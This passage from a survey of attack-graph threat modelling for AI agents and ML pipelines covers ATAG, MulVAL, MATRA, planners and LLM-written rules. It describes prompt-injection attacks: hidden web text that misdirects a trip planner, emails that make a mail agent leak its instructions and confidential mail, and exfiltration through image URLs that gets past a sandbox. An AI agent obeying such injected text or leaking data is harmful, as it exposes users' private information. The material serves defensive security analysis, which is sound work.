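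The module looks up the model behind each agent and writes a `vulExists` fact for every relevant record. An `llmEngine` fact links each agent to its model, and a `missingGuardrail` fact records that an agent lacks a particular check. The database has no field for guardrails, so the `missingGuardrail` fact has to come from the application's description or from the analyst.

Looking up weaknesses by model version makes the graph depend heavily on which models researchers have already attacked. The database has 44 records for 37 versions. The two case studies use seven weaknesses of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. If each of these has its own record, the other 36 versions share 37 records, so nearly all of them have only one. The trip planner described below needs three weaknesses to complete its attack path. With any other model in the database, the graph would then contain no complete path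 for the same planner, only because the records are missing.

The Attack Graph Generator runs MulVAL on these facts and a set of rules for agents. The Attack Graph Analyzer then extracts chains of attack steps from the graph. It starts from every rule that needs no earlier attack step and extends the chain one step at a time until it reaches a conclusion that leads to no further step. It also gives each agent and each chain a risk score.

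### The trip planner

The first case study is a travel application with three agents in a row. The city selection agent extracts the destination, dates and interests from the user's request. The travel research agent searches the web and compiles a guide, and the itinerary agent turns the guide into a plan. With minor changes to names and notation, the facts are:

```
inputAgent(citySelection).
outputAgent(itinerary, text).
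hacl(citySelection, travelResearch, json, output2Input).
hacl(travelResearch, itinerary, json, output2Input).
externalInteraction(travelResearch, internet, anySite, text).
externalInteraction(internet, travelResearch, anySite, json).

llmEngine(citySelection, gpt4oMini).
llmEngine(travelResearch, gpt4oMini).
llmEngine(itinerary, gpt4oMini).
vulExists(gpt4oMini, maliciousLink, jailbreak, integrity, unknown).
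vulExists(gpt4oMini, maliciousInteraction, jailbreak, integrity, unknown).
vulExists(gpt4oMini, maliciousContent, craftedContent, integrity, unknown).
missingGuardrail(citySelection, inputSanitization).
```

Three rules turn these facts into an attack path. An underscore matches any value.

```
vulnerableToPromptInjection(Agent) :-
    inputAgent(Agent),
    llmEngine(Agent, LLM),
    vulExists(LLM, maliciousLink, jailbreak, _, _),
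    missingGuardrail(Agent, inputSanitization).

vulnerableToExcessiveAgency(Agent) :-
    vulnerableToPromptInjection(PrevAgent),
    hacl(PrevAgent, Agent, _, _),
    llmEngine(Agent, LLM),
    vulExists(LLM, maliciousInteraction, jailbreak, _, _),
    externalInteraction(Agent, internet, _, _).

vulnerableToMisinformation(Agent) :-
    outputAgent(Agent, _),
    vulnerableToExcessiveAgency(PrevAgent),
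    hacl(PrevAgent, Agent, _, _),
    llmEngine(Agent, LLM),
    vulExists(LLM, maliciousContent, craftedContent, _, _).
```

The city selection agent receives user input, runs on a model with the link weakness and does not sanitise its input, so it is vulnerable to prompt injection under the first rule. It passes its output to the research agent, which can access the internet, so the second rule derives excessive agency: the agent does more than its task requires. The research agent passes its guide to the itinerary agent, and the third rule derives the attacker's goal, misinformation in the final plan. In Gandhi and colleagues' attack, a link added to the user's request led the research agent to a page with hidden text, and the finished itinerary sent the traveller to a place the attacker had chosen.

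These facts do not include the attacker's location. Any agent that receives user input counts as exposed, but the user who types a request into a trip planner is also the intended victim of the attack. An outsider would first need a way to change that user's request. ATAG's rules assume the attacker can do this, whereas MulVAL's network rules would treat it as a precondition.

The rules also omit an easier route. The research agent reads the open web, so an attacker could plant instructions on a page likely to appear in its searches without touching the user's request. The facts already include the flow of web content to this agent, but the first rule applies only to agents that receive user input, and the second requires prompt injection at an earlier agent. If the developer sanitised user requests and deleted the `missingGuardrail` fact, the graph would be empty even though the route through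 the web remained open.

Like the evasion fact for conventional models, `missingGuardrail` is either true or false, so in the graph an input filter that stops only some injected instructions blocks the step completely.

The original listings have the same kind of naming mismatch as the pipeline listings. The research agent is `travelResearch` in some facts and `travelRsrch` in others, and the itinerary agent also has two names. If the names were read literally, neither the second nor the third rule would apply, but the published graph includes both rules' conclusions.

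### The mail responder

The second application answers important mail automatically. An orchestrator receives a request from the mailbox's owner and delegates the work to four other agents. One fetches messages, one sorts them into categories, one ranks their urgency, and one drafts and sends replies.

Gandhi and colleagues attacked the application using only email. Their first message caused the categorising agent to add its own instructions to its output, which the drafting agent then sent back to them. They used what these instructions revealed about the application to write a second message. It led the drafting agent to search the mailbox for confidential mail and include excerpts in its reply, both of which the agent had permission to do.

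The rules for this attack derive six conclusions, which end in a data leak:

| Agent | Conclusion | Earlier conclusions it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Prompt injection | None |
| Fetcher | Fetching of malicious mail | Prompt injection |
| Categoriser | Manipulation by pressure | Fetching of malicious mail |
| Categoriser | Wrong category | Fetching of malicious mail |
| Drafter | Leak of instructions | Prompt injection, manipulation by pressure |
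| Drafter | Leak of mailbox data | Prompt injection, wrong category, leak of instructions |

The graph begins with prompt injection at the orchestrator, although the attacker's text enters through the fetcher. As in the trip planner, a filter on the owner's requests would remove every path from the graph, even though it would not inspect any incoming mail.

The rule in the last row treats the leaked instructions as necessary for the data leak, which implies that preventing the first leak would also prevent the second. The instructions helped the attacker write the second message, but someone who guessed how the application worked might have succeeded without them.

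This graph also exposes a problem with how the analyser lists paths. It follows one chain at a time, and four chains lead from the first conclusion to the data leak, but each omits something the attack requires. The shortest goes straight from prompt injection to the data leak and skips the leak of instructions. Because only one rule leads to each conclusion, the graph contains a single attack path, which consists of all six steps. A reader who saw four paths listed might think that blocking one would leave three.

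### How far the two case studies go

Gandhi and colleagues conclude that ATAG captured all the vulnerabilities and attack paths they had demonstrated. But they wrote the rules to describe those attacks, so the result shows that facts and rules can express attacks on agents, not that ATAG would find an attack nobody had thought of.

The evidence is also narrow. Both applications are small, use the same development framework and run entirely on GPT-4o-mini. The vulnerability database draws on three papers and the team's own attacks, and at least one record comes from the mail responder itself. Gandhi and colleagues report no rate of false or missed paths, and they leave larger applications to future work. A stronger test would be to generate a graph for an unfamiliar application, then have a separate team attack the application and count the successful attacks missing from the graph.

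### Starting from business harm

Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues (2026), in *MATRA*, work backwards from the harm an organisation wants to avoid. Their method has four stages:

1. The analyst collects documents, code and settings, and draws a diagram of where data moves and where it crosses from trusted to untrusted parts of the system.
2. The system's owner rates how badly the business would suffer if each asset leaked, changed or became unavailable. The analyst keeps only the threat sources with a credible motive and a way in. Together these give a list of harmful scenarios.
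3. For each scenario, the analyst builds an attack tree that splits the harm into objectives, then into known techniques from public catalogues, and finally into specific routes through this system.
4. The analyst judges how likely each route is to succeed against the existing controls and combines the results with the business impact into a risk rating.

Van hamme and colleagues apply the method to OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. They model a developer who runs an online booking platform alone and gives instructions to the agent through the messaging service Telegram. The agent answers customers' mail, browses the web, runs shell commands and can change the live customer database. The assessment identifies seven assets and nine harmful scenarios, eight of which have a high business impact. Van hamme and colleagues rate three of the nine in detail:

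| Harm | Cause | Default risk | Controls that reduce it to moderate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer data leaks | A customer hides instructions in a support mail | Very high | A list of permitted mail recipients and a filter on web addresses in replies, in addition to a sandbox |
| The platform stops working | A web page contains instructions to run a very expensive database query | Very high | Limits on query time, query cost and the number of connections |
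| Booking records become corrupted | The agent makes a mistake | High | A database account that can only read |

The most useful finding is that the risk of a data leak remains very high even with sandboxing, which isolates a program so that it can do less damage. OpenClaw can run shell commands in a container without network access, which stops an injected command from uploading customer data. However, the agent can still leak data through the messaging tool, which runs outside the container, or by including the data in the web address of an image, which the Telegram app loads automatically. Sandboxing does not help with the two database scenarios either, because the agent needs access to the database to do its job.

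These conclusions depend on how OpenClaw is built, and a reader can check them against its architecture. The risk ratings are weaker evidence because they rest on expert judgement, the booking company is hypothetical, and Van hamme and colleagues report no test of the attacks or controls. They also note that a tree can contain only techniques that the analyst knows or the catalogues list, and that the method may need changes for applications with several agents.

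MATRA's trees include instructions that arrive through mail, web pages and workspace files, so they cover the kind of attack route that ATAG's rules miss. ATAG is easier to update when the application changes, because an analyst can edit a few facts and run it again, whereas a MATRA user has to revise the affected trees by hand. An analyst could combine the two by using MATRA's list of harmful scenarios as the goals for a graph that ATAG generates.

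### The organisation's own agent as the starting point

The scenario with corrupted bookings has no attacker. The developer asks the agent to cancel all unpaid bookings more than 90 days old. The agent writes a valid database command but leaves out the condition about payment, so the database cancels paid bookings as well. Customers receive cancellation notices and another program attempts refunds.

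ATAG's rules can't represent this case because every chain starts with prompt injection. The rules by Bitton and colleagues for conventional pipelines are easier to adapt. They require a malicious principal, so an analyst could enter the agent itself as one:

```
malicious(bookingAgent).
```

The label is misleading for an honest mistake, but the logic is the same. The analyst gives the agent its real accounts and permissions as starting access, and the tool derives everything the agent could reach. On the developer's workstation, this would include a file containing the production database password and keys to outside services. The graph shows the greatest harm the agent could cause through the modelled routes, whatever the reason for its behaviour, but not how likely that harm is.

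Van hamme and colleagues recommend including accidental causes whenever an agent can use tools without human confirmation. For the booking example, they propose a read-only account, which would prevent the mistake but would also stop the agent from cancelling any bookings, as the developer asked it to do. They also suggest having a person confirm each change before the database saves it. This suits the task better but depends on what the person sees. Nguyen and colleagues warn that an approval screen may describe a direct change to a production database only with a phrase such as "Update customer record".

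### Finding agents, tools and permissions

ATAG and MATRA both need someone to describe the application. Many organisations don't know which agents they have, because employees install their own. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, point out that an agent on a laptop acts with its user's privileges and can install packages, schedule scripts and start MCP servers. These additions may remain after the agent stops, so even a complete list of agents can omit some of what they created.

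Canale and Soulis built Agent Detector, an open-source program that scans Windows computers for agents once an hour. Behaviour alone is a poor clue, because an agent typically keeps a connection to an online service and runs shell commands, and an ordinary script that installs software does the same. The program therefore checks whether the online service is a known provider of language models, and combines this with other evidence, such as configuration files and installed software.

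Canale and Soulis tested Agent Detector on 12 artificial agents and 9 harmless workloads, running each five times. Three of the harmless workloads were copies of agents, altered to contact an ordinary service instead of a language model. Two simple rules based on behaviour flagged all three copies, while Agent Detector flagged no harmless workload. With a standard user's rights, it detected each agent in most of its runs, although it detected two in only three runs out of five. These results somewhat overstate the program's performance, because they changed two of its rules after seeing earlier results from the same test, which they ran on a single workstation.

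In separate trials, the program missed an agent that ran for only five seconds, another inside a Linux virtual machine, and a third that reached its model through an unlisted intermediary. When an agent connected only occasionally, the program detected it in 15 of 40 randomly timed scans. Microsoft's Defender for Endpoint also discovers agents on computers, but Canale and Soulis say it overlooks home-made scripts because it relies on a list of known products.

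Once an organisation has found an agent, it still needs to know what the agent can do. One approach is to ask it. The SANS Institute's *Interrogators* (2025) presents Agent Interrogator, a program that questions an agent from outside without access to its source code. It first asks about general capabilities, then about the specific tools behind each one. The study questioned three versions of a deliberately vulnerable banking agent 20 times each:

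| Target | Result over 20 runs |
|---|---|
| Agent with two banking functions | Each function found in 19 runs; one run missed both |
| Same agent with added Gmail tools | First nine functions found in every run; later ones less often |
| Agent with no tools | No invented tools reported |

In the second version, the tool for replying to mail appeared in only 45 per cent of runs. This is a serious gap because a reply is one of the ways data can leave. An analyst who relied on a single run would probably miss the tool, and any path that needed it would be missing from the graph. Repeating the run helps. If each run were independent, the chance of missing the tool three times in a row would be 0.55³, or about 17 per cent. The SANS Institute study attributes the misses to a limit of five rounds of questions, so raising the limit may help more than repeating the run. The program also doesn't question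 tools that are themselves agents, so it maps only part of an application like the mail responder.

Reading configuration files avoids some of this uncertainty. Snyk's *Agent Scan* searches a computer for agents and MCP servers, connects to the servers and retrieves their tool descriptions. This is risky because starting a server means running the commands in its configuration file. By default, the program asks for consent in interactive use before it starts a local server. Agent Detector reads only the configuration files in the user's profile, so it misses servers that a developer has declared inside an individual project.

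Other open tools connect their findings. *agent-bom* draws a graph of agents, the MCP servers they share, their tools and the underlying software packages, and lists which attack paths to fix first. *AIHound* finds stored credentials for AI services and exports them to BloodHound, a program that displays attack paths, so that an analyst can see which servers and databases a stolen credential would give access to. An MCP server shared by two agents or a key stored in two places can link applications that their developers consider separate.

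Toxic flow analysis looks for dangerous combinations in these connections. Thoughtworks' *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (2025) explains that an agent is highly vulnerable if it can access private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. In Datalog, a simple version for one agent would be:

```
possibleLeak(Agent) :-
    readsPrivateData(Agent),
    readsUntrustedText(Agent),
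    sendsOutside(Agent).
```

This rule would flag the mail responder's drafting agent no matter how the attacker had learned its instructions. It would also flag almost any assistant that can read and answer mail, so it misses fewer leaks than ATAG's rules but is worse at separating urgent cases from ordinary ones. Invariant Labs (2025), which offers the analysis in its scanning tool, calls it the first principled approach to reducing the attack surface of AI applications. Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy, describes it as "still in its early stages".

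Pillar Security says its commercial product *RedGraph* maps every agent with its tools, data access and permissions, then confirms weaknesses by attacking them. The company cites customer testimonials but does not report how many agents or permissions the product misses.

Permissions are the hardest part to discover from outside. In the booking example, the risk depends on whether the agent's database account can write or only read. A list of tools would look the same in both cases, and the agent's answers might too. The analyst has to check the account's permissions in the database.

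## Choosing an engine to generate the graph

Once an analyst has described a system, a program combines the facts in that description into attack paths. MulVAL does this with a logic engine. A model checker or a planner can also do it, and researchers have recently had language models write the rules or draw the whole graph. The methods differ in how large a system they can handle and whether they track the order of the attacker's steps. With language models, it also matters whether the same description produces the same graph each time.

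### Running Datalog to its fixed point

A Datalog engine applies its rules to the known facts, adds any new conclusions to them and repeats. It stops when another round adds nothing, and the set of facts at that point is the fixed point. Here is a reduced version of the feature-store example, with traffic allowed in both directions between the web server and the store:

```
attackerAt(internet).
link(internet, web).
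link(web, store).
link(store, web).
flaw(web).
flaw(store).
trainsOn(fraudModel, store).

reach(H)   :- attackerAt(Z), link(Z, H).
reach(H2)  :- control(H1), link(H1, H2).
control(H) :- reach(H), flaw(H).
poison(M)  :- control(S), trainsOn(M, S).
```

| Round | New conclusion | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `reach(web)` | The internet links to the web server |
| 2 | `control(web)` | The attacker can reach the web server, which has a flaw |
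| 3 | `reach(store)` | The web server links to the store |
| 4 | `control(store)` | The attacker can reach the store, which has a flaw |
| 5 | `poison(fraudModel)` | The attacker controls the store that holds the training data |
| 6 | None | Fixed point |

In round 5 the engine also derives `reach(web)` again, because the store links back to the web server, but this adds no new fact. The process always ends because the rules can only combine names that appear in the input, and there are finitely many combinations.

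MulVAL reaches the same conclusions in a different order. It runs on XSB, a Prolog system that starts from the goal and works backwards. An ordinary Prolog system could loop between the web server and the store forever. XSB avoids this by tabling, which stores the answers to each sub-question and reuses them.

To turn the evaluation into a graph, Ou and colleagues added a final condition to every rule. XSB reaches this condition only when all the others hold, then writes the rule's name, conclusion and the facts it used to a file. Each entry in the file becomes a rule node.

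The file also includes the second derivation of `reach(web)`, so the graph contains a loop. The loop doesn't help the attacker, who must already control the web server to reach the store. But Ou and colleagues show that if a program deletes every arrow that closes a loop during a standard graph search, it can delete a real attack path, depending on which node it visits first. The safe test here is to remove `reach(web)` and check whether `control(store)` still follows. If it doesn't, the arrow from the store back to the web server is useless. Ou and colleagues left this test for future work.

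### Assuming that attackers never lose a capability

The procedure above only adds facts, so it relies on monotonicity. A rule also can't require the absence of something the attacker might cause, such as an alarm going off.

*Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis* discusses two attacks that break the monotonicity assumption. In port forwarding, the attacker relays traffic through a middleman machine and uses up a free port on it, so a second relay may have no port left. In the other, the attacker breaks in through a flaw and then patches it to keep rivals out. The paper still treats both as monotonic, because the first attacker can switch between the two relays and the second already has access to the machine. A laboratory at George Mason University had spent more than a year encoding exploits from penetration-testing courses and had found none that fitted the assumption worse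 than these two. This is decent evidence for the assumption in the network attacks of 2002, but it doesn't cover attacks on models.

### How the work grows with the network

Ou and colleagues derive MulVAL's complexity from the rule that has the most combinations to try:

```
netAccess(Attacker, H2, Protocol, Port) :-
    execCode(Attacker, H1, User),
    hacl(H1, H2, Protocol, Port).
```

An attacker who can run code on machine `H1` can connect to machine `H2` if the network allows it. `H1` and `H2` can each stand for any of the N machines in the network, which gives N² pairs. The other variables don't depend on the size of the network, so the evaluation takes O(N²) steps. Each step produces one rule node with a limited number of conditions, so the size of the graph is also O(N²). Building the graph takes O(N² log N) time because the program looks up each fact in an ordered table.

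Ou and colleagues tested this on simulated networks of up to 1,000 machines, using a desktop computer with 1 GB of memory. In the worst case, where every machine could connect to every other, the running time grew somewhat faster than N² but slower than N³, and the largest networks almost filled the memory. In a star-shaped network, the graph stayed the same size however many machines they added, because the only path led from the attacker to the hub and on to the target. The original version of MulVAL, which did not build a complete graph, needed even fewer computing resources. Ou and colleagues reported in 2005 that it could analyse thousands of machines in seconds once someone had collected the facts.

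The earlier monotonic method had a looser bound, which *Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis* gives as O(|A|² · |E|), where A is the set of conditions and E is the set of possible exploits. Ou and colleagues estimate that both sets grow with N², which makes the bound (N²)² · N² = N⁶. They call this a very conservative estimate, and they found no measurements of the method on large networks.

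The N² proof does not automatically extend to machine-learning systems, because a pipeline rule may involve three machines, such as a worker, the store it reads from and the store it writes to. However, the rule applies only where the input lists such a job, so the work should grow with the number of jobs, not the number of possible trios of machines. Bitton and colleagues demonstrated their rules on a network too small to confirm this.

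### Why a small graph can hold a million paths

Suppose an attack has 20 successive stages, and the attacker can complete each in either of two ways. Each stage needs one derived fact, two rules that lead to it and one primitive fact for each rule. The graph therefore has 101 nodes, including one for the attacker's starting position. An attack path makes one choice at each stage, so there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 paths. An analyst who read one path per second without a break would need 12 days. A 21st stage would add five nodes and double the number of paths.

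Before MulVAL could generate complete graphs, it printed separate attack paths, and Ou and colleagues ran into an exponential blow-up on a real network of only 20 machines. The polynomial bounds apply to the graph, not to a list of its paths, so a tool designed to list every path may fail on a system whose graph it could draw easily.

Finding one path with no unnecessary steps takes little computation, but finding the path with the fewest steps is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. An analyst who wants a short list has to settle for either a sample or a search that may be slow.

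A logic engine is still the best starting point for most machine-learning systems. Rules already exist for pipelines and, in ATAG, for applications built from agents. An analyst can also change a fact and rerun the tool with little effort.

### Model checking

A model checker searches the states an attacker can reach and reports those that violate a requirement, such as "the attacker never controls the training server". It scales worse than a logic engine because each additional yes-or-no variable doubles the number of possible states.

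Sheyner and colleagues' larger test used 229 such variables. *Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis* points out that a monotonic graph would need at most 229 nodes, one for each variable, compared with 5,948 in the state graph.

Ou and colleagues compared Sheyner's tool with MulVAL on fully connected networks with five flaws per machine. With ten machines, Sheyner's tool needed about 15 minutes, and its running time grew exponentially. MulVAL's times were too short to show a trend on the same chart. Sheyner's tool ran on an older, slower computer with a quarter of the memory, which explains some of the gap but not the exponential growth. Partial-order reduction can merge sequences that differ only in the order of independent steps, but Ou and colleagues point out that the graph may still grow exponentially.

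In return, a model checker can test requirements about time and order. For example, it can look for attacks in which the intruder reaches the goal before an alarm goes off, whereas the goal of a logical attack graph is a single fact. This could suit a small, critical part of a machine-learning system, such as the procedure for approving a new model and rolling it back. Order matters there, and a few dozen variables may be enough. The tests described here were all on computer networks.

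### Planning with actions and effects

A planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. The standard language for such problems is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A PDDL *domain* lists the available actions, each with preconditions that must hold before it and effects that hold afterwards. A PDDL *problem* gives the starting facts and the goal. Unlike a Datalog rule, an action can make a fact false.

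As an invented example, suppose a prediction service closes an account once it notices the mass of queries needed to copy a model:

```
(:action copy-model
  :parameters (?a - account ?m - model)
  :precondition (open ?a)
  :effect (and (has-copy ?m) (not (open ?a))))

(:action submit-crafted-input
  :parameters (?a - account ?m - model)
  :precondition (and (open ?a) (has-copy ?m))
  :effect (wrong-output ?m))
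```

The attacker wants to copy the model, craft an input that fools the copy and submit it to the real service. With one account, no plan exists, because copying the model closes the account that the attacker needs to submit the input. With two accounts, the planner finds a two-step plan. A monotonic Datalog version would show the attack as possible even with one account, because `open` would stay true after the model was copied. It would therefore not show that limiting each customer to one account blocks the attack.

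This precision can require a lot of computation. *SPEAR* (Podder, Caglar and colleagues, 2025) proves that deciding whether an attack path exists in its planning model is PSPACE-complete. Such problems need only a moderate amount of memory, but nobody knows a method that solves all of them quickly. If no action makes a fact false, a planner can decide in polynomial time whether a plan exists. MulVAL is fast because it has the same restriction.

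They also argue that monotonicity prevents an attacker from returning to a machine already visited. This objection is weak because an attacker who never loses access has no need to return. The account example is a better reason to use a planner.

*i-EXAM* (Podder, Ganim and colleagues, July 2026) describes an interactive tool built on SPEAR. The tool collects data from network and vulnerability scanners, converts the data to PDDL and shows an administrator several attack paths to a chosen machine. It can also suggest changes that block those paths, and a language model explains in plain language why the attack would then fail. The planner does the reasoning, so an error in the explanation doesn't change the result.

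The tool is proven to be sound, meaning that every plan corresponds to a path in SPEAR's graph of the network, and complete, meaning that every path in that graph corresponds to a plan. The proof matches each action to one edge of the graph, so it covers the translation from graph to PDDL but not the step from the real network to the graph. If the scanner overlooks a service, both the graph and the plans omit it.

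The evidence on scale comes from SPEAR and covers networks of up to 30 nodes. On random 30-node networks, the program took an average of 28 minutes to find two sets of changes that would block an attack, and the times varied widely. This search runs the planner many times, so the average doesn't show how long it takes to find a single attack path and isn't comparable with MulVAL's times. Podder, Ganim and colleagues write that a search heuristic consistently cuts the time by about half. The 30-node results support this, but the heuristic made the search slower in nine of twelve comparisons on SPEAR's test network of six servers.

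Both papers used computer networks. To use i-EXAM on a training pipeline, an analyst would have to add actions for attacks on models, since the tool's scanners and vulnerability databases don't supply them. That effort may be worthwhile if the attacker has limited resources, such as accounts, queries or time before the next retraining.

### Attack paths that a language model writes in PDDL

Writing PDDL by hand requires knowledge of both security and planning. *CVE2AP* (Cui, Scotti and Mirandola, October 2026) uses a language model to write it instead. The model reads the public description of one CVE and writes a PDDL domain that leads from the exposed system to the harm. Its instructions limit what the attacker may have at the start, list the usual stages of an attack and warn against common PDDL mistakes.

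A program then builds a matching PDDL problem and runs the Metric-FF planner on both. If the planner reports a syntax error or can't find a plan, the program returns the error message to the model, which can revise its output up to three times.

Cui and colleagues tested six models on 21 CVEs for which experts had already written attack paths. They varied the number of worked examples in the prompt (none, one or two), whether the model received the planner's errors, and whether it received a template. This gives 12 configurations and 252 attack paths per model. The table shows the averages for the best model and for the largest one they ran on their own hardware:

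| Check | GPT-5.5 | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| The PDDL is valid | 86.9% | 39.7% |
| The planner finds a plan | 78.6% | About a third |
| The text is similar enough to the CVE description or the expert's path | 53.8% | Over 20% |
| Another language model judges the path correct | 93.1% | Over 20% |

The planner's error messages helped most, raising the share of valid PDDL by up to 49 percentage points and the share with a plan by up to 41, depending on the model. Worked examples and templates had mixed effects. GPT-5.5's averages include the configurations without error messages, so its results with error messages should be better than the table's averages.

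The 93.1 per cent figure is somewhat doubtful because the judge, DeepSeek-R1, is also a language model and approved more paths than the planner could complete. If both figures cover the same outputs, at least 14.5 per cent of the paths passed the judge even though the planner found no way to reach their goal. The planner's check is limited too. The program builds the PDDL problem from the model's own domain, so a successful plan shows that the steps fit together, not that any real system meets the starting conditions. A model could make an unsolvable path solvable by deleting a precondition that the real attack requires.

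CVE2AP covers one flaw at a time, so it can't yet produce the path from the web server through the feature store to the model. Joining two generated paths would be difficult if the same condition had a different name in each. The test also included no attacks on models. A CVE may describe a flaw in a database or a machine-learning library, but an evasion weakness in a company's own model normally has no CVE for the program to read.

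### Graphs that a language model draws

With CVE2AP, a planner still works out whether the steps lead to the goal. A language model can also draw the nodes and arrows itself, without an engine. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, January 2026) does this with the logs of an AI agent that tests websites for weaknesses. The language model picks out items such as addresses, services and flaws, and connects them in the order of the attack.

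They compared the graphs that five models drew of five tests on real websites with graphs that security experts drew of the same tests:

| Test | Nodes in the expert's graph | Nodes in the models' graphs | Vulnerable nodes, expert | Vulnerable nodes, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4 to 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 7 | 6 to 7 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 to 9 | 3 | 2 to 4 |
| 4 | 10 | 9 to 13 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 14 | 10 to 14 | 2 | 2 to 4 |

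Each model needed less than a minute per graph, while the experts took 30 to 90 minutes. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that the models found 70 to 90 per cent of the experts' key nodes. That range can't hold for all nodes in every graph, because a graph with four nodes matches at most 44 per cent of one with nine. The measure also ignores the arrows, so a graph could score well with the right nodes in the wrong order. In the second test, GPT-4o noted that an interface was vulnerable but did not identify the flaw, which let users read other people's records. In the fifth, Claude Sonnet 4 marked parts of the test report as vulnerabilities. Both models are now old, so newer ones may make fewer errors.

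A more basic limitation is that these graphs show only what one tester tried, whereas a logical attack graph contains every path that follows from the facts and rules, including paths nobody has attempted. The drawn graphs have no rules that a reader could check, and some of their nodes describe writing the final report. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also acknowledge that a model produces a different graph each time it runs. Their software repairs some structural faults by ignoring loops and connecting stray nodes to the starting point, but connecting those nodes adds arrows that the log may not support.

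Drawing a graph is a quick way to summarise a long test log for a human reader, but it doesn't assess a system well because a missing path might mean that the attack is impossible, that the tester never tried it or that the model left it out. The comparison covered only websites.

### Rules that a language model writes for MulVAL

*Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting* (Stevanovic and Wachter, September 2026) uses language models to write MulVAL's rules and leaves the inference to MulVAL. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-4o turned attack descriptions into Datalog in advance. One layer of rules covers the general techniques in the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, a second covers specific weaknesses in web applications, and connecting rules link the two. The models are instructed to reuse a shared vocabulary that a person has reviewed, so that they don't invent a new name for every condition.

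MulVAL generates a graph without using a language model. Ordinary programs translate the output of three scanners into facts, and MulVAL applies the finished rules to them. The same facts and rules therefore always give the same conclusions, and a reader can trace any step back to a rule.

Stevanovic and Wachter tested the system on 54 web-security exercises, each with a known weakness that a player must exploit to win. MulVAL produced a graph that reached the attacker's goal in every exercise, typically in 25 seconds, of which the reasoning took less than three. But the graphs were often wrong about how the attacker would get there:

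| Result | Exercises |
|---|---|
| The graph includes every weakness needed to win | 28 |
| The graph includes some of them | 2 |
| The graph includes none of them | 24 |

In those 24 exercises, the graph led to a successful attack without the weakness that players were meant to use. The 100 per cent success rate is therefore a poor measure of quality. On average, 83.9 per cent of the paths in a graph had nothing to do with the intended weakness. Stevanovic and Wachter note that some of these paths might be real alternatives, but did not test whether any worked.

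They did not measure the accuracy of the generated rules. They inspected the web rules by hand and left formal validation for later, so the results don't show how many errors come from the rules. Some errors may have occurred because a scanner overlooked a weakness or the translation program dropped it. The rules were at fault in at least one exercise, because they did not cover its two weaknesses in enough detail.

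The exercises were web applications, with no training pipelines or agents. The approach should transfer to machine-learning systems better than CVE2AP does, because it can start from any written description of an attack, including those in MITRE ATLAS. The facts about the pipeline would still have to come from a source other than the scanners.

### Checking generated rules

The quickest check is for syntax. A program can confirm that the engine loads every rule, that each predicate has the same number of arguments everywhere and that no variable appears only once by mistake. Metric-FF checked a generated domain in milliseconds. Syntax checks would also catch some of the naming errors in the published rules for pipelines and agents, which people presumably wrote by hand.

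A valid rule can still be wrong. Suppose a language model wrote this in place of the last rule in the Datalog example:

```
poison(M) :- reach(S), trainsOn(M, S).
```

Under this rule, an attacker only has to connect to the store to alter its contents. With the original facts, both the faulty rule and the correct one lead to the conclusion that the attacker can poison the model, so that case doesn't expose the error. If the tester removes `flaw(store)`, only the faulty rule still leads to that conclusion. A set of known-answer cases therefore needs to include systems in which the attack should fail. The tester can build a case in which the attack works, then remove the facts behind one condition at a time and check that the conclusion disappears. The ten-condition poisoning rule for pipelines would need 11 cases.

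These cases test only the conditions that their author thought of, so someone who understands the attack should also read the rules. The reviewer has to check whether an attacker needs each condition and whether the conditions together are enough. A second language model can help sort the rules, but DeepSeek-R1's generous marks for CVE2AP suggest that it shouldn't make the final decision. If there are too many rules to review them all, it makes sense to start with those that appear in the most paths.

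The analyst can check how much the result depends on chance by having the model write the rules several times from the same description, running each set on the same facts and comparing the conclusions. Comparing the text of the rules is less useful, because differently worded rules may have the same effect. If a path appears with only some of the rule sets, a person should examine the rules that produced it. Even when all the sets agree, they may be wrong, because a model can make the same mistake every time. Once the analyst has chosen and corrected a set of rules, they can reuse it unchanged in every later assessment.

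## Scoring and ranking attack paths

An attack graph can contain more paths than an organisation has time to investigate, so analysts score each path and start with the highest. Most scores combine the attacker's chance of success with the harm that would follow. The wrong path can rank first if analysts count the same flaw several times or treat numbers that aren't probabilities as if they were.

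### Likelihood times impact

Bitton and colleagues define the risk of a node `a` as its impact `I` multiplied by its likelihood `LH`:

`Risk(a) = I(a) × LH(a)`

Impact is the harm that follows if the attacker reaches the node, and likelihood is the chance that the attacker reaches it. The method is adapted from earlier work by Stan and colleagues on network attack graphs.

The calculation starts at the primitive facts. A fact that records a weakness gets a likelihood below 1, and every other fact gets exactly 1. A program then works towards the goal. A rule node is an AND node, so the program multiplies the likelihoods of everything the rule requires:

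`LH(AND) = LH(a1) × LH(a2) × ... × LH(an)`

A derived fact is an OR node. If two rules lead to it, the formula is:

`LH(OR) = LH(a1) + LH(a2) − LH(a1) × LH(a2)`

The subtraction is necessary because the sum counts the cases in which both rules succeed twice. This is the inclusion-exclusion rule. For three rules, the program adds the three likelihoods, subtracts the product of each pair and adds back the product of all three. A shorter formula gives the same result for any number of rules:

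`LH(OR) = 1 − (1 − LH(a1)) × (1 − LH(a2)) × ... × (1 − LH(an))`

For example, an attacker who must exploit a web server (0.71) and then a database (0.61) succeeds with likelihood 0.71 × 0.61 = 0.43. A separate route with likelihood 0.35 raises the overall likelihood to 0.43 + 0.35 − 0.15 = 0.63.

Both rules assume independence, meaning that success at one step doesn't change the chance of success at another. In practice, steps often succeed or fail together, because a skilled attacker does better at all of them and an alert security team makes all of them harder. The product then underestimates the probability of success at an AND node, and the inclusion-exclusion formula overestimates it at an OR node.

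The default value of 1 can also distort a ranking because it treats the analyst's assumptions about the attacker as certain, including the surrogate data and task knowledge that the poisoning rule requires. If the chance that the attacker has surrogate data is only 50%, the likelihood of the whole path should be half as large.

### When two paths share a flaw

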